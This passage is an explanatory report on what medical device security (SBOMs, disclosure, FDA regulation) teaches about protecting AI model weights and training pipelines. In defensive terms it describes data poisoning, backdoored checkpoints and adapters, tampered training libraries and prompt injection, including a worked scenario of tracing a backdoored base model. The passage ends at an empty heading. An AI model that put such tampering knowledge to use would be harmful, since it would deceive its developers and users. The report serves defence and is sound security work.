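# What medical device security teaches about protecting AI model weights and training pipelines

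## Medical devices and AI systems as targets for tampering

Medical device security protects equipment such as pacemakers, infusion pumps and patient monitors from people who might tamper with its software. Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators have worked on this for more than a decade. The work is difficult because the products stay in use for many years, a bad repair can injure the patient, and much of the software comes from other firms. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. An AI model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who can alter those numbers, or the data and machines behind them, can alter what the model does. Some of what device makers learned should therefore be useful to AI developers, but it is less clear how much, because the two kinds of product reach their users in different ways and probably attract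 different attackers.

### Connected devices and the people responsible for them

Under US law, the term "medical device" covers everything from tongue depressors to programmable pacemakers, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023). A connected medical device contains software and communicates with other equipment. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (Deb, Lupu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital patient with diabetes and heart trouble. A glucose sensor takes a reading every five minutes and sends it by Bluetooth to the patient's phone, which passes it to the manufacturer's server. A pacemaker reports to the hospital network through a hub, an MRI scanner sends its images to an archive, and the doctor views all of this data on a dashboard. Doctors can also adjust an implanted pacemaker by radio, which spares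 the patient an operation but gives attackers a target. The paper cites a figure of more than 3,850 connected devices in a typical US hospital.

Security practices from office computing do not always suit medical devices. A password on a ventilator would keep strangers out, but a patient could die if a nurse forgot it in an emergency. Tampering can also be harder to notice than breakage. Staff know at once when a ventilator's motor seizes because the airflow stops, but a scanner still seems to work after someone alters its images, so the doctor reads false images without knowing it.

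No single party can secure such a device alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes security as a shared responsibility, a phrase that recurs in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its current guidance to manufacturers. According to the FDA's web page *Cybersecurity*, manufacturers are responsible for watching for risks in their products, hospitals are responsible for defending their networks, and both should act when a risk appears. Many manufacturers use software from the same component suppliers, so one supplier's mistake can raise safety concerns across a broad range of devices. The FDA itself reviews devices before sale, monitors them afterwards, and can direct a manufacturer to warn users about a flaw and fix it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) cites an industry council's finding that manufacturers and hospitals still understand this division of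 responsibility unevenly.

Medical devices also become harder to secure as they age. Every product eventually reaches its end of support, when the manufacturer stops all service and security becomes mainly the user's responsibility. IMDRF's *Principles and Practices for Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2019), a draft guide by an international group of regulators, defines a legacy device as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current threats. Many legacy devices are old, but a badly designed new one also qualifies.

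Device makers used to hand over a product for the hospital to run. In *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, a 2026 paper from the non-profit research company MITRE, Chase, Coley and colleagues point out that a manufacturer whose device depends on cloud computing becomes a partial operator of the device, and relies on cloud companies that device regulation does not cover. Such a manufacturer is in much the same position as an AI company that runs its model for customers.

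### One model from raw data to a user's query

Suppose a company is building a model that answers questions in ordinary language. It starts with raw data from open sources, vendors and other software. Engineers clean the data, turn it into training sets and hold back a portion for testing. An attacker may be able to interfere at this stage without breaking into the company, by publishing web pages that its collection software will pick up. This is usually called data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants.

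The company then trains the model. A program repeatedly feeds the model batches of data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, using a large number of processors. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. The company usually trains first on a broad body of text (pretraining) and then on narrower examples of the behaviour it wants (fine-tuning), testing as it goes and returning to earlier steps when the results are poor. The data, code, machines and steps together make up the training pipeline. Someone with access to it could rewrite the training code or edit the checkpoint from which the next stage starts. Altering only the test data would not change the model, but it might keep the company from noticing a defect.

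Training produces a set of files that contain the final weights. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, describes three ways to deploy them: the developer can publish the files for anyone to download, install them on an organisation's own machines, or run them in the cloud. All three involve storing and copying the files, and each copy gives an attacker a chance to substitute an altered file. The altered file could contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only someone who knows the trigger can set off.

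The last stage is deployed inference, in which a server that has already loaded the weights into memory combines a user's question with instructions the operator wrote in advance, runs the model and returns an answer. An attacker could change the serving software, the copy of the weights in memory, or the operator's instructions, which according to Chase and colleagues "effectively act as code". An attacker can also slip commands into the text that the model processes, which is called prompt injection. This is a borderline case of tampering because it leaves the weights and the software unchanged.

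How far a change spreads depends on where it happens. Chase and colleagues warn that interference with an algorithm during development would affect every system deployed from it, whereas a change on one server should affect only the people who use that server. Some systems also keep learning from new data while in use, which gives an attacker among the users a way to influence the weights. Chase and colleagues add that such a system may skip the check against a fixed test set that could have revealed the attack.

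### Tampering and theft

Tampering is an unauthorised change to data, code, weights or a running system, whereas theft is taking a copy. Security specialists distinguish the two using terms that appear in the IMDRF guide. Data has integrity if nobody has altered it without authorisation since it was created, and confidentiality if nobody unauthorised has seen it. A thief who copies a weights file breaches its confidentiality but not its integrity, so the original model works as before. A developer who publishes weights openly gives up confidentiality on purpose, but users still need to know that the file they downloaded is the one the developer issued.

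Theft and tampering require different defences. Encryption and limits on who can read a file help against theft. A developer guarding against tampering needs limits on who can write to the file, and cryptographic signatures that expose any change. Theft can still help an attacker tamper with a model later. Chase and colleagues note that some attackers probe a model only to prepare a later attack. A stolen copy would let them do this in private and for as long as they like.

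Medical device security has mostly focused on protecting integrity and keeping equipment available. IMDRF limits its guide to the potential for patient harm and excludes privacy breaches. This focus is a reason to expect device security practices to be more useful against tampering with model weights than against theft of them.

### From laboratory demonstrations to law

Researchers worried about attacks on devices well before regulators did.

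- 2008: Halperin and colleagues, in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, analysed a defibrillator that had been on the US market since 2003. They partly worked out its radio protocol with an oscilloscope and a software radio, and then built attacks on it. Denning, Kohno and Fu (2008), in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, list the results: an attacker could learn the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off therapies and induce fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm.
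- 2012: GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012) followed demonstrations on a defibrillator and an insulin pump. The FDA had not considered deliberate attacks when it evaluated either device, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Hacking Threats to Implantable Medical Devices Call for Improved FDA Oversight*, a statement on the audit. Outside the laboratory, "no such actual incidents are known to have occurred", in a line from the audit that appears in FDA Law Blog's *GAO Report on Potential Information Security Risks for Certain Devices* (2012).
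- June 2013: The FDA issued its first cybersecurity warning, a general one to device manufacturers and hospitals.
- December 2016: The agency published FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), on handling flaws in devices already on the market. It complemented guidance from 2014 on what manufacturers should submit before sale.
- March 2023: Section 524B took effect, a US law that sets security requirements for new devices containing software.
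- February 2026: The FDA reissued its guidance on submissions before sale. The reissue mainly swapped references to an old quality regulation for references to its successor, as Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reported.

Fifteen years passed between the defibrillator study and a law that specifically addressed the problem. The guidance documents are recommendations, and a manufacturer may take another approach if it meets the legal requirements. Caution about side effects may explain some of the delay. Experts told GAO in 2012 that efforts to reduce security risks might impair an implant's performance.

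### Eighteen warnings and no known injury

*Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) collects all 18 cybersecurity communications that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025. Menon rates 17 of them high in severity and the other, a general warning from 2013, moderate to high. Most describe a way for an unauthorised person to get into a device or the systems around it. One concerned pacemakers in about 465,000 patients, and another concerned operating systems used on more than 2 billion devices of all kinds. The FDA's list still had the same 18 entries in 2026. The agency states there that it is not aware of any patient injury or death associated with these cases, or of anyone deliberately targeting specific devices in clinical use.

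Menon did not apply a formal scoring system, so "high" is a qualitative judgement. The word "breaches" in the title is too strong, since the warnings concern flaws, not break-ins. The FDA says only that it knows of no injuries. Some could have gone unrecognized, because a patient who received a wrong dose through tampering might look like one whose illness got worse.

The evidence for a trend is even weaker. Menon counts four communications from 2013 to 2017 and 14 from 2018 to 2025, and takes the rise as a sign that vulnerabilities are becoming more common. But 13 of those 14 came between April 2018 and September 2022, and only one in the 28 months after that. The count may depend at least as much on how hard researchers were looking, or what the FDA chose to publicise, as on how vulnerable the devices were. It also leaves a lot out. An FDA infographic, apparently covering the decade to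 2023, gives 68 cybersecurity-related recalls and 13 incidents that the agency managed.

The record is decent evidence that people found serious weaknesses in finished products, and that manufacturers and the regulator responded with patches, recalls or advice to disconnect the equipment. It is not evidence that attacks were prevented. GAO repeats an FBI figure that 53% of connected medical devices and similar equipment in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022. The US health department found no sign in the available data that exploiting device flaws was a common way to attack hospitals. If about half the equipment was open to attack and hardly anyone attacked it, that is probably due more to a shortage of attackers than to the quality of the defences.

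The attacks that did disrupt devices were cruder. In 2017, WannaCry, a form of ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment), hit devices from at least two manufacturers. A ransomware attack on the cloud services of the radiotherapy company Elekta affected cancer treatment at over 170 facilities, according to Chase and colleagues. Ransomware literally tampers with files, but it makes a system unusable, so the victim finds out immediately. Both cases are therefore weak evidence of how well device defences would work against an attacker who wanted a machine to keep running and give wrong results.

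### When a practice carries over

A security practice carries over from medical devices to AI if the condition that made it work in devices also holds for AI. Adoption by device makers and a lack of known injuries are not enough reason to recommend a practice to AI developers. This test is an inference from the two fields, not an established standard, and it has to be applied case by case because AI systems differ from one another as much as they differ from pumps.

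Menon recounts that Medtronic recalled 11 insulin pump models in 2019 because it had no update that could make them safe. The recall was possible because owners could return their pumps. A developer that runs its AI model on its own servers can do better by replacing the weights for every user at once. But once a developer has published its weights, it cannot recall them because it has no way to collect the copies.

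Medical devices and AI models also differ in where they run and who controls updates. Devices are spread across hospitals, homes and bodies, while many models run from a few data centres. Central deployment lets a company deliver a fix quickly, but it also lets a malicious change spread quickly. A device manufacturer writes the update, but a hospital or doctor often has to install it, and GAO lists dependence on the manufacturer's process as a cause of delay. An AI company that hosts its own model can both write and install updates. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the company can offer them a corrected version but cannot make them use it.

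Flaws are also harder to find and repair in an AI model than in a medical device. An engineer who suspects a fault in a pump's software can rerun the code on the same input, watch it fail and correct the line responsible. Chase and colleagues explain that this seldom works for a model because the output may vary from run to run, there is no good way to step through the logic, and nobody can be completely confident that a fix will always hold. The difficulty lies in the weights, while the software around them has the same kinds of coding errors and design flaws as any other software, so methods used for devices should suit it fairly well.

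The last condition is that AI systems face attackers similar to those that medical devices have faced. Device makers have mostly dealt with researchers who reported what they found, and hospitals with criminals who wanted a ransom. A well-funded attacker would probably put far more effort into compromising a model that thousands of businesses depend on than into compromising an insulin pump, so a defence that was good enough for devices could fail for AI even if every other condition holds.

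## Knowing what is inside: component inventories for devices and models

A hospital that hears of a flaw in a common piece of software has to find out which of its devices use that software. This used to be difficult because buyers could not see what software their devices contained, and manufacturers did not always know either. *Briefing on MDM/HDO experience during execution* (2019), a progress note from a pilot project of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports that when a few manufacturers tried to list their devices' components, some had no central record of them.

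Manufacturers, hospitals and regulators settled on a fairly simple remedy, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the software components in a product and how they relate. An AI developer can use the same kind of list for the libraries that load and run a model. It is less clear how much a list would help with the model itself, since weights can't be separated into components the way a pump's software can.

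### Flaws in other companies' code

In October 2019 the FDA warned of 11 flaws, known together as URGENT/11, in a piece of networking software called IPnet. An attacker could use them to take over a device remotely, change how it worked or stop it working. The original vendor had apparently stopped supporting IPnet, but some manufacturers had licences to keep using it. IPnet was also part of at least six operating systems, and some versions of these may not have contained the flaws, so a hospital could not tell whether a pump was vulnerable just from the name of its operating system. Manufacturers had already notified customers about devices including an imaging system, an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine, and the FDA expected more to be identified.

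Five months later the problem was SweynTooth, a set of 12 flaws in the software development kits that seven vendors supplied for their Bluetooth chips. JD Supra's *SweynTooth cybersecurity vulnerabilities* reports that many hundreds of products were involved. Manufacturers that bought the chips typically built the vendor's flawed code into their devices. An attacker could then crash a device by radio, freeze it, or reach functions meant only for authorised users. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, quoted the Department of Homeland Security as saying that affected devices "may include" pacemakers and blood glucose monitors, which suggests that the department had no list of them. According to HHS, the US health department, the only known remedy was a patch from the manufacturer. Before a patch could be written, someone had to trace a chip vendor's kit to a particular product.

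A flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events, caused a bigger scramble in December 2021. The flaw let attackers run their own code on the machine. Menon notes that Log4j was widely used in consumer and business software and in medical devices. Many programmers had shipped it without choosing it, because another library included it, and a manufacturer that searched only its own code would miss those copies.

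Five of the 18 FDA communications in Menon's table, all dated between October 2019 and March 2022, concern software that many manufacturers shared.

### How an SBOM works

An SBOM is a file that other programs can read. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what it should now contain. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this document with 17 partner agencies to replace an NTIA version from 2021. Each component gets eight fields, which for one copy of Log4j would look roughly like this:

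- Name and version: log4j-core, 2.14.1.
- Producer: the Apache Software Foundation.
- Identifier: `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`, a standard form of name that a program can look up.
- Hash value and hash algorithm: a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the file, and the method it used. Any change to the file gives a different fingerprint.
- Licence: Apache 2.0.
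- Dependency relationship: which other component includes this one.

Nine more fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, its date, the tool that produced it and the author's digital signature. If the author leaves a field blank, CISA wants them to say whether they do not know the answer or are withholding it.

The 2021 version called for only the top layer of components because the tools of the time could list little more. The new version calls for all components, including those that other components bring in, which is how Log4j got into so many products. A hospital with a complete list can also conclude that a flaw does not affect a device if the flawed component is not listed. If the list is incomplete, that conclusion could be wrong.

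Two inventory formats are in wide use. SPDX began as a way to track software licences and is now an international standard. CycloneDX came from the security community and has been a standard of the industry body Ecma since 2024. CISA advises organisations to accept either, and dropped a third format, SWID, for lack of use.

A matching tool looks up each SBOM identifier in a catalogue such as the US National Vulnerability Database, where each entry describes a flaw and the product versions that have it. It returns the matching flaws, usually with a severity score. When a new flaw appears, the hospital searches the SBOMs it already holds and does not need a new one from the manufacturer. Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) report in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* that a single matching tool, Dependency-Track, sent one free database 202 million requests in 30 days in 2022, each covering up to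 100 components.

A match shows only that the component is present. The product may never call the faulty function, or its settings may block the attack. Radanliev and colleagues cite an estimate from another source that about 95% of the flaws in listed components cannot be exploited in the finished product, and give this as a main reason software users do not ask for SBOMs. The figure probably varies a lot between products. Even if the true share is much lower, a hospital that telephoned the manufacturer about every match would waste most of its calls.

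The manufacturer can prevent this with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which gives the status of one flaw in one product: affected, not affected, fixed, or still under investigation. A pump maker might state that its product contains the faulty Log4j but never passes outside text to it, and the hospital's tool would then drop the alarm. Manufacturers often publish these statements in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format for security notices. But the hospital has to trust the manufacturer, and a mistaken "not affected" would hide a real vulnerability from everyone who relied on it.

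### What the hospital pilots found

NTIA brought manufacturers and hospitals together in 2018 to see whether this was practical. Its *Software Component Transparency* (2019) describes the first trial, in which Abbott, Philips and Siemens Healthineers wrote SBOMs for devices the hospitals already owned. Each manufacturer covered only one or two devices and did much of the work by hand. The hospitals, including the Mayo Clinic and NewYork-Presbyterian, loaded the SBOMs into their security monitoring systems or wrote scripts to read them.

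All the hospitals quickly found components with known flaws. They also saw that the lists could help before purchase, because a buyer who knows a device contains a weak component can plan from the start to isolate the device on the network. General-purpose formats worked well enough that the industry did not need its own.

The main difficulty was that no authority decides what to call a component or its supplier, so the manufacturers chose names that seemed sensible and the hospitals matched them to the database by hand, with varying success. No manufacturer supplied dependency information. The lists gave the version of an operating system but not its patches, and they could not show bad configurations. Hospital security staff also noticed that an SBOM reveals ways to attack a device, which is presumably one reason manufacturers like to control who sees it. Nobody checked whether the lists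 were accurate or complete, and the hospitals all remarked that there was no process for doing so.

The second trial was larger, with seven manufacturers and eight healthcare providers. NTIA's *Healthcare SBOM Proof of Concept* (2021) counts 52 documents and some first experiments with VEX. It also lists goals the participants did not reach, including component hashes, which were the most important gap for protection against tampering. A hospital can look up known flaws by name and version, but it needs a hash to tell a genuine copy of version 2.14.1 from an altered one. The participants also did not get as far as having a manufacturer take in SBOMs from its own suppliers.

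A third phase began in 2022 and focused on "not affected" statements and ways to share the files, according to CISA's *Software Bill of Materials Healthcare Proof of Concept WG* (2024). The participants started with a shared folder, then worked on a central repository with Health-ISAC, the health sector's organisation for sharing security information. Hospital staff can use the repository for free, manufacturers decide which customers see which files, and its software updates the matches with known flaws every hour.

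None of these reports measures a benefit, such as hours saved or flaws fixed sooner. CISA states in its 2026 document that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster to a new flaw than those without, but gives no figures. The evidence of demand is better. Radanliev and colleagues repeat an estimate that 27,000 organisations were using Dependency-Track, most of them software developers, and SC Media reported that hospitals were writing SBOM requirements into their purchasing contracts. Searching a file is probably quicker than writing to every manufacturer, but nobody seems to have shown by how much, or whether it makes patients safer.

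Even without such evidence, Section 524B of US law requires an SBOM for every new "cyber device", which roughly means a device that contains software and can connect to the internet. The FDA recommends that the list cover the manufacturer's own code, bought and open-source components, and whatever those depend on. It should also state whether each component is still maintained and when support ends. With that information, a hospital or regulator in 2019 could have seen that a device relied on the abandoned IPnet before anyone found a flaw in that software. The manufacturer should also list every known flaw in the device, assess the risk of each, and explain how it would update or replace a component that its supplier no longer supports.

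### Extending the list to models

Most of an AI system is ordinary software, which a software bill of materials (SBOM) covers. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and training details. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies set out the idea in June 2025 in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 elements in seven groups. The group warns that such an inventory does little for security unless an organisation connects it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

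The name AIBOM can mislead, because Radanliev and colleagues use it for an inventory that automated programs keep up to date, not for a list of what went into a model. An SBOM made when software is built does not show what the program loads later, and their proposal is meant to address this weakness. They tested their system on statistical software and report that it captured such changes better than existing tools for recording how a computation ran.

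#### Base model and adapters

Most companies build a model by taking somebody else's weights and training them further, so the record of a model's origins, its lineage, is probably the most useful part of an AIBOM. The G7 list has fields for a model's name, version, producer, identifier and hash, but it puts lineage in the free-text description, including any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled (used as a teacher for a new model). A developer can also record lineage more formally as a dependency, because the G7 definition of that term includes one component being "largely derived" from another.

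CISA's general SBOM guidance defines a dependency more narrowly, as a component that another component needs to operate. A fine-tuned model does not need its base model once training is over, so a company that followed only the general definition could leave the base model out and still have a correct list.

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes the behaviour of a base model, and it usually comes as a separate file. The G7 list has no separate element for adapters, although a developer could enter one as another model. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, says developers should document the origin of checkpoints and of pre-trained models that they incorporate through adapters. This seems right, because a malicious adapter can change the answers without changing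 the base model's file or its hash.

#### Datasets

The G7 list includes each dataset's name, hash, licence, sensitivity and origin, and how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled it. The Coalition for Secure AI adds the proportions in which training draws on each source, such as 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. Someone who raised the forums' share to 40% would change the model without altering any dataset, so every dataset hash would still match. The coalition therefore wants developers to record the mixture cryptographically as well.

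#### Training code and serving software

The G7 list covers training code in much less detail. A developer can link to a description of the training methods and name the libraries the model depends on, but no element covers the exact version of the training code or the machines that ran it. The infrastructure group covers software needed to "deliver and run" the system, which would include the serving library and the firmware but not necessarily anything from the training cluster. The Coalition for Secure AI wants every library used in training pinned to a specific version with a known hash, partly because an altered package could silently change the data before it reaches the model.

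Serving software is the part that most resembles a medical device. It includes the library that loads the weights, the runtime, the filters on questions and answers, and often a database from which the system fetches documents to add to the user's question. All of these have names and versions, and many companies use the same ones. But a pump's software may stay the same for months, while a company that hosts a model can change its servers several times a day. CISA acknowledges that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the company and its customers, and suggests that customers could fetch a snapshot automatically when they need one.

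#### File hashes and formats

The G7 list includes a hash of "the weights or model file". General SBOM guidance does not clearly include one, because CISA defines the component hash for executable files and lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code. Weights are data that a program reads, so on a literal reading of that guidance, a company could issue a complete SBOM for an AI product without listing the file that determines its behaviour.

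The two main formats can already hold most of this information. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models. Developers can attach a model card to it, which is a short document on how the model was trained and what it is for. SPDX has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. *Minimum Elements*, one developer's proposal on GitHub for the checking tool sbomqs, matches an early German list of AI elements to CycloneDX fields and lists each training dataset as a component of type "data". A tool like this can find empty fields but would not catch false entries.

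### A compromised library and a compromised checkpoint

Suppose a company downloads a base checkpoint from a public site, trains it further on its own support conversations, and serves the result to customers as an assistant. It uses the same open-source library for training and serving. The library's maintainers then announce that somebody inserted malicious code into version 4.2, which was available for nine days. Radanliev and colleagues mention a similar case in ordinary software, an attempt to plant a backdoor in SSH (a program for logging in to remote machines) through a smaller library called XZ.

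A month later the company gets a second warning. The publisher of the base checkpoint has discovered that an intruder replaced the file on the public site with a backdoored version. The two incidents raise these questions.

| Question for the company | Where it can look |
|---|---|
| Which servers run version 4.2 of the library? | SBOM for the serving software |
| Which training machines used version 4.2, and when? | SBOMs for the training machines, if anyone made and kept them |
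| Which checkpoints did those machines read or write? | AIBOM, if it ties each checkpoint to a training run |
| Did the malicious code alter any weights? | Neither |
| Did the company download the altered base checkpoint? | AIBOM, from the hash |
| Which of its models descend from that checkpoint? | AIBOM, from the lineage |
| Does the backdoor still work in those models? | Neither |

Fixing the servers is the easy part. The company searches its SBOMs for the library, finds the affected machines and replaces the software, as a hospital would hope to do with Log4j. A VEX statement would probably help less here than with an accidental flaw. A product may never call a faulty function it contains, but an attacker who can choose where to put malicious code will usually make it run as soon as the program starts.

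Training machines are harder to inventory. SBOMs mainly accompany software that one organisation supplies to another, and nobody outside the company receives its training cluster, so the company may not have made SBOMs for it. If it did, it may have overwritten them at the next update, and a list of what is installed today doesn't show what ran in March. The company needs dated copies and a record of which training run produced which checkpoint.

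A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was calculated. If the malicious library changed a few weights while saving a checkpoint, and the company then calculated the hash from the saved file, later checks would still match. To find the change, the company would have to repeat part of the training on clean machines and compare the results, or test the model's behaviour and hope to find whatever the attacker intended.

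A hash is more useful for the second warning, at least at first. The publisher can announce the bad file's hash, and the company can compare it with the one in its AIBOM if whoever downloaded the file recorded it. But the company's own model will not match, because further training changed the weights and therefore the hash. A search for the bad hash across the company's servers would find nothing, even though every server was running a descendant of the bad checkpoint. Only the lineage record connects the company's model to that checkpoint, and it has to include models the company distilled from the base model as well as those it fine-tuned.

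The company then has to decide what to do with the descendants. A device maker can replace IPnet and keep the rest of its software, but a developer cannot remove the base model from a fine-tuned one. It can start again from a clean base or try to find out whether the backdoor survived the extra training. Neither an SBOM nor an AIBOM will help with the second option. The developer can, however, use the AIBOM to identify the affected models. Without one, a large company might spend weeks tracing them through old configuration files and people's memories.

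### What a list of ingredients cannot show

Version numbers are so useful to device makers because other people keep a public record of the flaws in each version. Radanliev and colleagues put the number of newly published software flaws at more than 30,000 a year. Matching components to known flaws depends on that record, and weights and datasets have nothing comparable. The G7 list includes a "vulnerability referencing" element, which is meant to link to a database of known flaws in the model, but it allows a link to the developer's own security page instead.

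Such a record would be hard to build. Everyone with log4j-core 2.14.1 has the same faulty code, so one database entry covers them all. But a weakness in a model is often a tendency to misbehave on some kinds of input, and further training may strengthen or weaken it. Many fine-tuned models also exist at only one company, so outsiders are unlikely to examine them. A narrower list, containing only hashes of base checkpoints known to have a backdoor, looks feasible because so many developers start from the same few files. It would catch only exact copies, though, because converting the weights to another file format or storing them at lower precision changes the hash.

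An inventory also relies on what the supplier declares. The hospitals in the first NTIA trial took the lists on trust, and the 2026 guidance has done little to change that. The author's signature shows who issued an SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but CISA treats accuracy and completeness as outside its scope. A software buyer can partly check the list by running a tool over the finished program to look for components missing from it. A model buyer can recalculate the hash and count the parameters but cannot reliably recover the list of training datasets from the weights, so the buyer would probably never know if the supplier left one out.

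Even an honest and complete AIBOM could list a poisoned dataset, with the correct name and hash, because the developer didn't know it was poisoned. Many developers also regard their training data as a trade secret, so the versions customers see are likely to have many details marked as withheld. This matters less for tracing a compromised checkpoint, because the people who most need the full lineage are the developer's own staff, who can keep it without publishing it. They have to record it during training, because much of it will be impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

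## Learning of flaws: coordinated disclosure between researchers and makers

A hospital can search its inventories for a faulty component only after somebody has found and reported the fault. In medical devices that person is often an outside researcher, who could also publish the discovery at once, sell it or keep quiet. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder and the maker work together on a fix and on when to publish. AI developers can use CVD almost unchanged for flaws in their software, but it works much less well for flaws in how a model behaves, because these are hard to reproduce and there may be no patch to release.

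### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that an infusion pump accepts dose commands from any radio transmitter nearby. The researcher first needs somewhere to send the report. A manufacturer with a disclosure policy publishes an address, often with an encryption key so that nobody else can read the message, and explains what outsiders may test. If the manufacturer has no address or doesn't reply, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. The FDA recommends that manufacturers acknowledge each report. A researcher who hears nothing may conclude that the company is ignoring the problem and go public.

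The manufacturer's engineers then try to confirm the flaw by repeating the attack on their own pump. If it works, they have to find out which other pump models and software versions share the faulty code.

Next they rate its severity. The FDA suggests judging separately how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. For ease of exploitation, it points to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whose factors include whether the attacker must be physically present, whether they need a login, and whether working attack code exists. For harm to patients, it offers a five-level scale from temporary discomfort to death. The manufacturer combines the two to decide whether the risk to patients is acceptable. In one of the FDA's examples, a badly configured database let strangers read patient records but not edit them, and the manufacturer judged the risk acceptable.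 It might well have decided otherwise if strangers could have changed the records.

Both sides keep the flaw secret while the manufacturer writes and tests a fix, a period called an embargo. Researchers usually set a deadline for it, because a manufacturer that could delay publication forever would have little reason to hurry. CERT/CC's long-standing default is 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has generally allowed 90.

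The process ends when the manufacturer or a government agency publishes an advisory on the agreed date. The advisory lists the affected products and versions, describes the flaw and its severity, and sets out the steps users should take. The flaw also gets an identifier in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that a hospital's matching tool can find it. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that in 2026 the US agencies CISA and NSA, with agencies from Japan and the Netherlands, advised software makers on running such a process.

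### St. Jude and Animas

In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices and in the monitors that patients kept at home. Without telling St. Jude, it took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling. MedSec's payment depended on how the firm's bet against St. Jude turned out. Muddy Waters published a report that August, and St. Jude's shares dropped the same day. MedSec argued that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would probably have buried a private warning. St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms for defamation.

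Patients had no good way to tell who was right. Researchers at the University of Michigan examined one of the supposed crashes and found that a device would show the same error messages if it wasn't connected to a heart. But other parts of the report were correct. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the home monitor had exploitable flaws, and St. Jude released a patch for it. A firmware update for the pacemakers followed later that year.

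The disclosure of a flaw in Johnson & Johnson's Animas insulin pump was quieter. Woods, Coravos and Corman (2019), in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, recount how Jay Radcliffe, a researcher at the security firm Rapid7, found that the pump and its remote control communicated by unencrypted radio, so a stranger might be able to send commands to the pump. Johnson & Johnson had recently drafted a disclosure policy that invited such reports. The company investigated and rated the safety risk as low because of protections already in place. It then worked out a response with Radcliffe, informed patients and doctors, and kept the FDA up to date.

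The Animas case went better for patients, who heard about the problem and what to do about it at the same time. St. Jude's patients waited about five months between the first alarming headlines and the first patch. MedSec also had a financial reason to make the flaws sound as frightening as possible, whereas Radcliffe had no known financial motive. Still, two cases can't show that CVD produces faster or better fixes. St. Jude did repair its products, possibly sooner than it would have without the publicity, and the Animas flaw may have been easier to handle calmly. Woods and his co-authors also chose the Animas story to promote a set of principles that includes working with outside researchers.

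### Policies, information sharing and legal protection

Four months after the Muddy Waters report, the FDA published its guidance on devices already on the market, which recommended that every manufacturer adopt a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy. The scandal probably did not prompt this recommendation, because the agency had already issued a draft in January 2016, but it must have made manufacturers easier to persuade.

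The guidance also urged manufacturers to join an information sharing and analysis organisation, whose members tell one another about threats and flaws. A member that learns of a flaw in a shared component can check its own products before the flaw becomes public. Manufacturers normally have to tell the FDA when they correct a dangerous flaw. To encourage them to join, the FDA said it would not enforce this rule if nobody had been seriously hurt, the company met deadlines for warning customers and supplying a fix, and the company took an active part in such an organisation.

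MDIC, a partnership between device companies and government, also encouraged manufacturers to adopt CVD policies, in a report that a law firm helped write. The announcement of the report advised manufacturers to assess security issues case by case with experienced lawyers, which suggests that legal concerns had been holding them back. Since 2023, Section 524B has required the maker of a new connected device to submit a plan for handling flaws that includes CVD.

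Researchers also had legal worries. Woods and colleagues write that many manufacturers had threatened researchers with legal action for identifying flaws. US copyright law restricts breaking the digital locks on a device's software, even for the device's owner. In October 2016, an exemption took effect for good-faith security research, including research on medical devices. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people doing such research under the main anti-hacking law. Neither step prevents every kind of lawsuit, so many disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

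Device manufacturers have adopted public disclosure processes steadily but slowly. MedCrypt's *What Medical Device Manufacturers Should Learn in 2021* (2021) found them at 17 of the 40 largest manufacturers, up from 13 in 2019. Medcrypt's *What the Medical Device Industry Can Learn From Past Cybersecurity Vulnerability Disclosures* (2025) put the number at 27, so a third of the largest companies still had no public process two years after Section 524B took effect.

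### Why a rise in advisories can be good news

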